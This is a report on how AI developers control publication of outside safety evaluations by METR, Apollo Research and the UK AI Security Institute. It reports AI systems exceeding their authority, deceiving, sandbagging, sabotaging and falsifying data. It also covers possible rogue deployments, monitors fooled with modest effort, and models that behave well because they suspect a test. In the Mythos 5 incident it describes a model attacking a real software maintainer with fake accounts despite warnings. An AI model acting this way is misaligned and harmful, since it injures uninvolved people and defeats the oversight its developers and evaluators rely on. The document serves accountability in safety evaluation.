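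Readers who see only the final text can't tell why the list of criticisms got shorter, or how good the developer's argument was before an outsider helped repair it. The argument's original quality matters because most of a company's internal safety decisions have no outside reviewer. In October 2025 METR gave the number of earlier objections but apparently did not publish the earlier draft, so readers know that about half of the objections disappeared but not what they all were.

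METR published both versions of its reviews in March and May 2026. It recommended that readers use its review of the original Opus 4.6 report, and it gave the same advice in May. The versions can differ a lot. For example, one of Anthropic's central claims was that its training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. In the first review, METR mostly agreed with this claim but found significant issues with the analysis behind it. In the second, METR agreed without qualification and rated the analysis sufficient.

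The May versions differ even more sharply on the survey. METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence in the original review but none in the updated version, because it assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount. Anthropic had not yet published the correction, so anyone who read only the updated review and the uncorrected risk report would have seen METR approve a presentation that still contained the error. METR promised a further review if the corrected report contained other changes that materially affected its opinion.

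Comparing the two versions also reveals smaller changes. In its first Opus 4.6 review, METR wrote that the changes since Opus 4.5 "are significant enough" that the older model's behaviour could not provide strong reassurance. In the second, METR wrote that they were "plausibly" significant enough, and it removed a suggestion that Anthropic support its claim with experiments. METR said in general that it had updated some passages in case Anthropic had partly resolved a disagreement, but it did not explain this change, which outside readers could not have detected from the second version alone.

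METR also dropped some objections after Anthropic answered them in private. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models, and METR originally objected that the company had not analysed the cause. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. METR left the answer out of its review rather than redacting it, and Anthropic did not add it to its risk report, so readers know only that METR was satisfied. METR labelled such cases "issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can at least see where they are relying entirely on METR's judgement.

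### A jointly edited summary for Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR conducted the evaluation under an unpaid agreement, with different editorial terms from the reviews. According to METR (2026), it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic included it in the model's system card.

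METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of which was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Because METR signed off on the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could not attribute to METR any wording that METR had rejected. But METR did not say which changes Anthropic had made, so readers cannot tell METR's original wording from Anthropic's edits. In the risk report reviews, METR had said how many passages changed and why. METR mentions no veto in its note on the summary, but Anthropic controlled the system card in which the summary appeared.

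Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also placed the company's own summary ahead of the shared text. In that summary, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR had cautioned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the opening pages might think that outside testers had confirmed Anthropic's position on the threshold.

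### The end of the veto

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six-member team could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

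The old terms applied slightly longer to work already under way. On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues had started the review before the announcement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could still veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor changes in response to its feedback, including to wording and methodology. They expected different terms in future.

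Two weeks later METR published a review of another section of the same report, on automated research. Anthropic's power over this review was narrower. It could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) does not include a veto in its summary of these terms.

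METR's disagreement with Anthropic was also more serious this time. In May, METR had shared Anthropic's conclusion but disputed the support for it. This time, METR agreed that the models covered by the report, which described the situation on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it questioned Anthropic's judgment of whether they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

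*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version METR saw. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

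This comparison is now public, so Anthropic evidently did not insist on keeping every difference between the two versions secret. OpenAI had been stricter in the gpt-oss review, where it had such a comparison removed. The Anthropic comparison was probably more damaging, because it showed that the public wording conveyed less uncertainty than Anthropic had expressed in private.

But Anthropic also removed far more than it had under the old terms. Alongside the review, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said in the study that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed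 up other developers' work.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the loss more serious, because readers can't rely on METR's summary as easily as they could if the evidence were clear, and other researchers would gain much more from seeing it themselves.

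The growth in redactions probably has more to do with access than with the loss of the veto. The October review was based on one document that Anthropic had written about itself. For the November study, METR had extensive internal data, much of which would interest a competitor. Still, a company that loses its veto over conclusions has more reason to redact the evidence for them. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot stop METR from saying that it disagrees, but it can make the disagreement hard to check by redacting the evidence behind it.

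### What Anthropic has promised outside reviewers

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including changes to the scope and transparency of redactions and to the governance and review of risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, may request an outside review. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

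A power to request a review does not by itself give the reviewer a right to publish it. The Trust could receive a highly critical assessment that the public never sees. The assessment might still be useful if the Trust acted on it, but it would not let outsiders check whether the Trust had done so.

Anthropic made a more direct commitment on publication in its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said that METR "will publish the results of its risk assessments". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

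A public promise makes a blocked report much harder to hide, because people now expect METR's results to appear. It is weaker than a contractual right, because a company can revise an announced policy. It also doesn't specify how much evidence will be published with the conclusions, and the November study shows how large the gap between the two can be. The sentence on publication names only METR, although the same announcement lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

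## Approval of individual facts instead of the whole report

In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Under the agreements, each company could decide which of its own non-public facts METR could publish, but none had the right to approve or veto the finished text. METR published the results on 19 May 2026 as the Frontier Risk Report.

In the report, METR assessed whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down (*Progress Report*, 2026).

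A veto over the whole joint report would have let each company block evidence about the other three. Control over individual facts avoids this problem because Google, for example, has no say over a fact about Meta.

METR also had this limit in formal agreements. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on the negotiations, and METR wrote that the agreements gave participants no right to approve the industry-level report. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would not block its conclusions. But the new terms did not become standard. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its whole text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

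### From private answer to public report

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR did not tie the exercise to a product launch, so no company had a release waiting on the result.

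METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR combined the approved facts with public information and its own tests.

Suppose that an imaginary participant called Larch told METR that a faulty update had switched off its agent monitoring for nine days in January, and that nobody had noticed at the time. METR would put this in Larch's private report, perhaps adding that an agent could have used those days to start a small rogue deployment. Larch would then have three options:

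| Larch's decision | What METR could publish about the outage |
|---|---|
| Approve the fact | "Larch's agent monitoring was off for nine days before anyone noticed." |
| Approve it without the name | "At one company, agent monitoring was off for more than a week before anyone noticed." |
| Refuse | Nothing |

If Larch approved the fact with its name, customers and regulators could ask whether it had fixed the problem. Anthropic accepted this kind of exposure in the real report, METR's Frontier Risk Report. A METR researcher had spent three weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and had disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR added that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR had published an account of the exercise in March, but it first discussed some of the findings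 in this report.

If METR left out Larch's name, the outage would support its conclusion about the industry almost as well, but nobody could hold Larch responsible, and readers would suspect the other participants too. Larch would also be hard to keep anonymous in a group of four. Each of the others would know that the outage was not its own, which leaves three candidates, and a former employee might recognise the exact length. METR might therefore have to change "nine days" to "more than a week".

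If Larch refused, METR could ask it to reconsider. If Larch refused again, METR could still conclude that agents might escape notice, as long as it had other evidence it could publish. Readers would lose little if another company had approved a similar fact. But if the outage was METR's best evidence, the published argument would be weaker than METR's full argument.

Using evidence from four companies therefore makes each refusal less damaging, unless all four want to protect the same kind of information. For example, METR judged that companies could probably monitor their models by reading the models' reasoning. It based this partly on private information about the models' architecture, which showed that none of the most capable models could do long serial reasoning without writing it down. All four companies would presumably refuse to publish those details, so readers have to trust METR's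 interpretation.

### The silent exit

METR let each company leave the pilot without the public being told (a silent exit) until the company approved its first piece of non-public information for the report. Since METR wrote the private reports before it asked for approval, a company could apparently read what METR had found and then leave. Larch, for example, could read about its nine unmonitored days, withdraw, and be left out of the public report.

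An exit is weaker than a veto in one respect, because the other companies' evidence still appears, but it is also harder to detect. Outsiders could have noticed a veto of METR's Opus 4.6 review, but they would not know that anything was missing after a silent exit.

METR offered the exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A company that joined in February could not know what METR would find, so the exit made joining less risky. The exit also fitted METR's usual secrecy, which covers even the names of the developers it works with, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

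There is no public evidence that any company used the exit. METR lists Amazon, as well as the four participants, among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. But the Amazon listing may refer to separate work, and METR presumably would not advertise a partnership with a company that had left in secret.

The exit still makes the report harder to interpret as a description of the industry, because the company with the weakest safeguards would have had the most reason to leave. If that was the company that left, METR's remaining evidence would make the industry look safer than it was.

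### What METR left out by choice

Some information is missing because METR chose not to contest its removal. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it wanted to maintain its working relationships. A company could therefore remove a detail without a good reason if METR did not think the detail was worth contesting.

METR also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Any careful author would cut such claims, but METR may have applied this test more strictly to criticism than to praise. It did not say whether it also dropped flattering claims that were equally weak and marginal.

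METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, either. In its progress report, for example, it wrote that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality". METR did not name the company with the worst system in that report, although a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want to know.

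However, a ranking might have made the report less complete, because the company at the bottom could have left before approving anything. Companies could leave in secret, which increased this risk and gave METR a reason to avoid comparisons.

### The courtesy draft

One week before planned publication, METR sent the participants a draft and told them explicitly that this was a notice, not a request for approval. METR then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies had suggested.

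Even factual additions can make a report more favourable. In the invented case, Larch would have much more reason to mention that it had since installed an alarm than to mention a second outage. METR can reduce this bias by asking about other outages before adding the alarm to the report, but a week leaves little time to investigate the answer.

### The redaction summary statement

METR put a redaction summary statement covering all four companies at the start of the report. In it, METR said "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report explicitly noted otherwise.

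Readers can infer from this that METR marked the important redactions where they occurred and considered the companies' other redactions unimportant. But a reader who sees only the opening statement cannot tell how many redactions METR marked, if any.

METR said in its footnote that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. These removals did not lead to a "qualified" statement or notes in the text. METR did not define "qualified" there, but evidently meant a statement warning readers that a company had redacted something important to the conclusions.

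Larch's outage shows when a redaction might require a warning to readers. If METR had five published examples of monitoring failures and Larch removed the outage as a sixth, the statement could stay as it was. But if METR had written that monitoring was generally reliable, and the outage was strong evidence against that, it would need to warn readers, perhaps by writing that one company had redacted information important to METR's conclusions about monitoring.

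METR called deciding which redactions to mention "a subjective judgment call". This decision is especially difficult when a company removes many small details. METR might reasonably treat each of ten minor incidents as unimportant, even though readers would see a pattern in all ten that they could not see in one published example.

The statement also covers only information that METR had seen. If Larch never told METR about the outage, there would be nothing to redact. METR had to rely on the companies' own statements for some important facts, including that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It is also unclear whether the phrase "participating companies" would include one that had left.

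Later statements gave readers more information. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October 2026 review by saying what powers Anthropic had over the text and whether it had used them. METR did the same, with clear qualifications, in its November study of AI research at Anthropic.

### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. In September, Gyges (2026) made a broader version of this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.

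Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

METR does not depend on the companies for money and cannot accept donations from their employees. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But only the companies can give METR access to their unreleased models and incident records, and they can withdraw that access.

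METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it, but said it stood by its claims and conclusions. It called the pilot "an excellent step forward" towards a model that others could repeat, and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

This reply is convincing about what METR published, such as the finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, which no company would have chosen to advertise. It is less convincing about what METR left out, since a report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the worst fact about a particular company. Criticism of four companies together also harms each of them less than the same criticism of one.

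In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued for a stricter standard, under which evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own views on difficult scientific questions and more easily tell whether a company had picked an overly friendly evaluator.

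The pilot fell short of that standard wherever METR alone decided that a redaction was too unimportant to mention. Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. If METR published only that "one company" had lost its monitoring for a week, Larch's competitors would not learn how the update had disabled it or how to prevent the same failure.

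Cotra accepted that evaluators cannot publish everything, partly because companies redact intellectual property. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts METR used.

### The second exercise and METR's current terms

METR's website lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026. This was probably its study of AI research at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot's process in late 2026, but this study covered only one company.

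METR also went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The terms differed from the pilot's in several ways:

| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
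| Power over the text | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public facts | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Notice of redactions | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Leaving the exercise | Silent exit until the first approval | METR mentions no silent exit |

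Anthropic's power over individual facts hardly changed, but readers learned much more about how it used that power. METR described the right to disclose redactions as part of its general approach to transparency, published on 14 October. In the pilot, it had cited no such policy and had decided for itself which redactions were worth mentioning. METR now refers readers to the October publication for its current principles on working with AI companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

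By the end, a silent exit was hardly possible either, since Anthropic had announced in October that METR would publish its results.

But Anthropic was the only company in the exercise, so METR had no other participant's evidence to replace what Anthropic removed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

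METR suggested two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Readers have to weigh these explanations without seeing most of the private evidence.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions also covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR could say it had seen no such bottlenecks, but readers could not check where it had looked. Mowshowitz thought METR was hinting at a stronger case than Anthropic had let it publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and he suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

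## How findings by Apollo Research and government institutes are cleared

METR usually tells readers whether a company could change or block its text. Apollo Research and the government institutes have tested many of the same models, but readers mostly have to infer their review terms from survey answers, system cards and the reports themselves. A developer may have reviewed the text even if the evaluator has published no terms, and the contract may forbid the evaluator to describe the review, as one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published would.

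### Apollo's findings in system cards

Many of Apollo Research's findings reach the public through documents that the developer controls. Apollo's overview of its work, *A Science of Scheming*, lists 16 sets of system-card findings from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI releases, three Anthropic and one Meta. Apollo describes the scope and a key finding of each assessment in a sentence or two, but doesn't say whether the developer reviewed or edited its words.

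System cards vary in how much of Apollo's own wording they include. In May 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Anthropic quoted Apollo in its system card, including Apollo's advice against deploying that snapshot inside or outside the company. Anthropic released a later version and said it had fixed the underlying problem.

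The advice was very awkward to publish alongside a product launch, so Anthropic evidently did not use its control of the card to hide bad news in this case. Oddly, Apollo's own list includes the finding about deception but leaves out the advice, so someone who relied only on Apollo's website would have learned less than someone who read Anthropic's card.

In its one-sentence entry on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Apollo reports that it declined to provide any formal assessment. Anthropic's system card explains why. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave well only for that reason. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The passage refers to Apollo in the third person, so readers cannot tell whether Apollo wrote it, approved it or only supplied the facts.

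Apollo's refusal was still useful to readers. If Apollo had reported only that it saw no severe misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, Anthropic could have presented a brief look as a clean result. Because Anthropic disclosed the refusal, readers also knew that an evaluator had started work and stopped. They would not have known this after a silent exit from METR's pilot.

Apollo's findings in OpenAI's system cards compare new models with earlier ones. In March 2026, Apollo reported that a near-final version of GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In April, it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than models including GPT-5.4. In July, it reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

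Each of these conclusions compares a model with its recent predecessors. If the risk rose slightly with every release, all three conclusions could be true even as the total increase became large. Readers would need the measured rates from each round to notice this, and OpenAI decides which figures go in its cards.

Some of Apollo's key findings on OpenAI models are not reassuring, however. Apollo found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and denied its previous actions, and that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research.

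Apollo has sometimes published its own account as well. When OpenAI released its system card for o1 in December 2024, Apollo published a paper with detailed explanations and additional results, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). Readers could check OpenAI's summary against Apollo's longer account. The paper covered six frontier models, so they could also compare o1 with models from other companies.

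Apollo also had more reason than METR to explain its editorial terms. Some of its income in 2024 came from commercial contracts with governments and AI companies, and readers will reasonably want to know whether a paying client could edit the results.

### Apollo's advice to NIST

Before most of these tests took place, Apollo had described how it thought evaluators should release findings. In December 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI evaluation. Apollo replied that evaluators might inform a government agency of noteworthy results by default. If it was unclear whether a finding should be public, for example because someone could misuse it, the evaluator could plan publication with the agency first. Evaluators should normally publish results that were safe to release and invite outside criticism.

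In this scheme, a public body helps decide what is too dangerous to publish. A developer making that decision has a commercial interest in the outcome, because dangerous findings are often embarrassing too. But an agency would be a poor judge of trade secrets, because it might not know which architectural details a competitor would value. An evaluator that used confidential information would probably still have to consult the developer about trade secrets.

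Apollo also argued to NIST that developers should not know an outside tester's methods, because they might consciously or unconsciously train their models to pass the tests without fixing the underlying danger. A detailed draft report would reveal those methods. Suppose Apollo planted a fake password in a file to catch a model cheating, and described the trick in its draft. The company could use that description to train its next model, whether or not it removed it from the public report, and this could make later evaluations less reliable.

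Apollo told NIST that feedback from other researchers had led it to rerun a variation of an experiment on deception and improve the final paper. Researchers who see only a two-sentence summary in a system card can't give that kind of feedback.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The clearest public account of the terms comes from the companies. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which publication arrangements had applied to outside evaluators and let them choose several. OpenAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, gave these answers:

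| Arrangement | OpenAI | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may publish after release without approval | Yes, if they test the released model independently | Yes |
| Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Yes, for details of pre-release testing | Yes |
| Company commits in advance to print an independent report unredacted | Not selected | Yes |
| Company publishes the report after review and possible redaction | Yes, as excerpts | Yes |
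| Company writes its own summary | In some cases | Not selected |

xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so it had no arrangements to describe.

Zhipu's answers look the most generous, but they are difficult to check. The company declined to name its evaluators and wrote that it "intended" to share its model with them, so it is unclear whether any testing had taken place. Its commitment to print reports without redaction cannot be verified until there is a report to examine.

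OpenAI confirmed that pre-release results need its approval, which matches its contract excerpts. The evaluation excerpts in its system cards are "mutually agreed upon or written", but OpenAI has the final say over the card. When OpenAI writes its own summary, it shows the evaluator the text before release, so the evaluator can object if it is misleading. OpenAI did not say that the evaluator could block the summary.

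If Apollo found before release that an OpenAI model sabotaged its overseers' work in 8 per cent of test runs, Apollo would need OpenAI's permission to publish the figure. After release, Apollo could repeat the test on the public model and publish the new result without permission.

Repeating a test on the public model limits how long a developer can keep a finding secret, but the public version may have filters that hide the behaviour, and the company may not show the model's raw reasoning. If the problem appeared only in an early snapshot, as with Claude Opus 4, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. The new result would also arrive after customers had started to use the model.

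OpenAI says it offers not to retain evaluators' interactions if they request this and it is technically feasible, which it is not always before release. If OpenAI keeps the records, it can see the tests and the model's answers before it receives a draft. It could then dispute the findings, retrain the model or prepare a public response while the evaluator is still writing.

### What a state institute adds

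Government institutes also rely on developers for early access. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute described joint research, testing and feedback on safety improvements, but did not say who could approve a public report. The British institute does not appear to have published any terms on such approval from its access agreements either.

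A government institute can brief ministers or security agencies on its findings, as far as its agreement allows, whereas in 2023 METR could report an alarming result only to the company that had built the model. A developer that delays an institute's public report therefore does not necessarily keep the findings from the government. Officials could then press the company to change the model without the public learning of the problem.

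Governments can also withhold findings for security reasons. If a test showed that a model could help design a pathogen, the government might classify the result even if the developer wanted to publish it. A reader of a public report with little detail could not tell whether the company had removed material for commercial reasons or officials had removed it for security.

Freedom-of-information law might help answer that question. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, so a journalist could ask for a developer's comments on a draft report. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so no such right applies to them.

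The department could refuse on several grounds. Section 41 of the Act protects information a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, and section 24 protects national security. The last two exemptions require the department to weigh the public interest in disclosure. American law has similar exemptions for classified material and confidential commercial information.

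These exemptions cover some documents more clearly than others. A description of Anthropic's training methods, supplied in confidence, would clearly fall under section 41. A score that the institute measured itself was arguably not obtained from Anthropic, so the department might need another ground to withhold it. The most revealing document would be an email in which a company asked officials to soften a conclusion, and the department would probably find it hard to justify withholding the whole email as a trade secret.

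### From joint tests to separate reports

The American and British institutes jointly wrote the first government reports on tests of unreleased models. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and gave the developers their findings well before publishing them. The joint reports appeared in November and December 2024, after the models were out. Testers circumvented Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried, according to the report on that model.

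The British institute has since published on its own about models that outsiders could not freely use. AISI examined Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, describes the methods.

The institute published outputs from an unreleased snapshot of an Anthropic model. Terms like those in OpenAI's contract excerpts would have kept those outputs confidential, so either Anthropic gave permission to publish them or its agreement with the institute did not require permission.

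UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The finding matters for safety, but it also suggests that Anthropic had built a very capable model, so we can infer little from it about how Anthropic would treat a finding that hurt its reputation.

Some institute findings also appear in company documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites a British test from Anthropic's card when discussing safety regressions. The institute published a technical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in addition to the section in OpenAI's card. A separate report lets readers see what the company left out of its version, although the company may have reviewed both.

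### The Mythos 5 incident

The best test of this arrangement was a British evaluation that went wrong in the summer of 2026. The institute had asked seven models to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

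In the worst run, Mythos 5 could not solve its challenge and looked for another way in. It submitted a malicious change to a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

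The institute detected the activity on 28 July and published its first account a week later. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute notified GitHub before publication, contacted other affected parties, and was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not say whether either company saw the text before publication. If they did, they had only a few days to review it. On the day of publication, Anthropic told reporters that it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more about this incident" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), which suggests that the company did not yet have the full evidence.

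In September Anthropic announced that it would assess the institute's transcripts itself. Both organisations published on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. The British researchers returned to the point before the model submitted the malicious code. During a long task, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary that serves as its memory. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was genuine. They then let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about its target.

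With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They concluded that the model probably showed a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task.

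They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5.

The two organisations interpreted the improvement in newer Claude models differently, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in a comparison of their accounts:

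| | UK institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | The most serious run, plus new experiments on several models | The most serious run and eight others |
| Why newer Claude models attacked less | Better alignment or greater awareness of being tested; the evidence could not separate them | Better alignment training may have contributed |
| Relation to the other account | Shared and discussed findings with Anthropic | Published alongside the institute's "independent report" |

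The institute had good reason to be cautious. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while newer Claude models suspected this much more often. The newer models might have refused to attack because they had better values, or because they guessed what the researchers were measuring.

This disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic did not control the institute's conclusions. Mythos 5's behaviour was already public by October, so Anthropic had more at stake in how the institute explained the progress of its newer models, which it was selling. The institute published an interpretation that made that progress look less certain. If the two organisations had written a joint summary, as METR and Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, they might have settled on a vaguer sentence, and readers would not have learned that they disagreed.

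### Who had seen what before October

In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute wrote that Anthropic had performed its analysis independently, but Järviniemi and colleagues also describe working closely with Anthropic, with both groups sharing and discussing findings. Each side therefore probably knew the other's main results before publication and had a chance to dispute them.

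A company that is told an evaluator's findings can correct factual mistakes. If it also reads the draft, it can object to the headings, word choice or order of the paragraphs. Järviniemi and colleagues do not say in their account of the collaboration whether Anthropic read their draft or could have asked for changes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) opens by noting that it appeared alongside the institute's report. The shared date shows that the two organisations coordinated publication, but they could have done so without sharing drafts. Three days earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had told readers of their METR review what Anthropic could veto or redact. The institute included no similar note, though two sentences would have been enough.

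The institute and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could use versions without sensitive information. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted transcripts. In the published excerpts, they marked removed or paraphrased text with square brackets, often containing a label such as "[maintainer]" or "[range codename]".

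These brackets show where something is missing and roughly what it was. Most of the visible removals protect the maintainer, other outsiders or the design of the test, and none obviously protects Anthropic. The brackets wouldn't reveal an excerpt that the researchers left out entirely.

The excerpts of raw reasoning in the main text all come from Claude models. That is natural where the subject is Mythos 5, but the researchers also chose excerpts from Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as their two examples of models believing that their tools were returning invented results. GPT-6 Astra stated this belief in 89 per cent of runs, far more often than any other model. The researchers may have saved the Astra material for their separate report, or OpenAI may have been less willing to have its model's raw reasoning published, as it was after the Hugging Face incident. The researchers give no reason,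 so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a restriction or an editorial choice.

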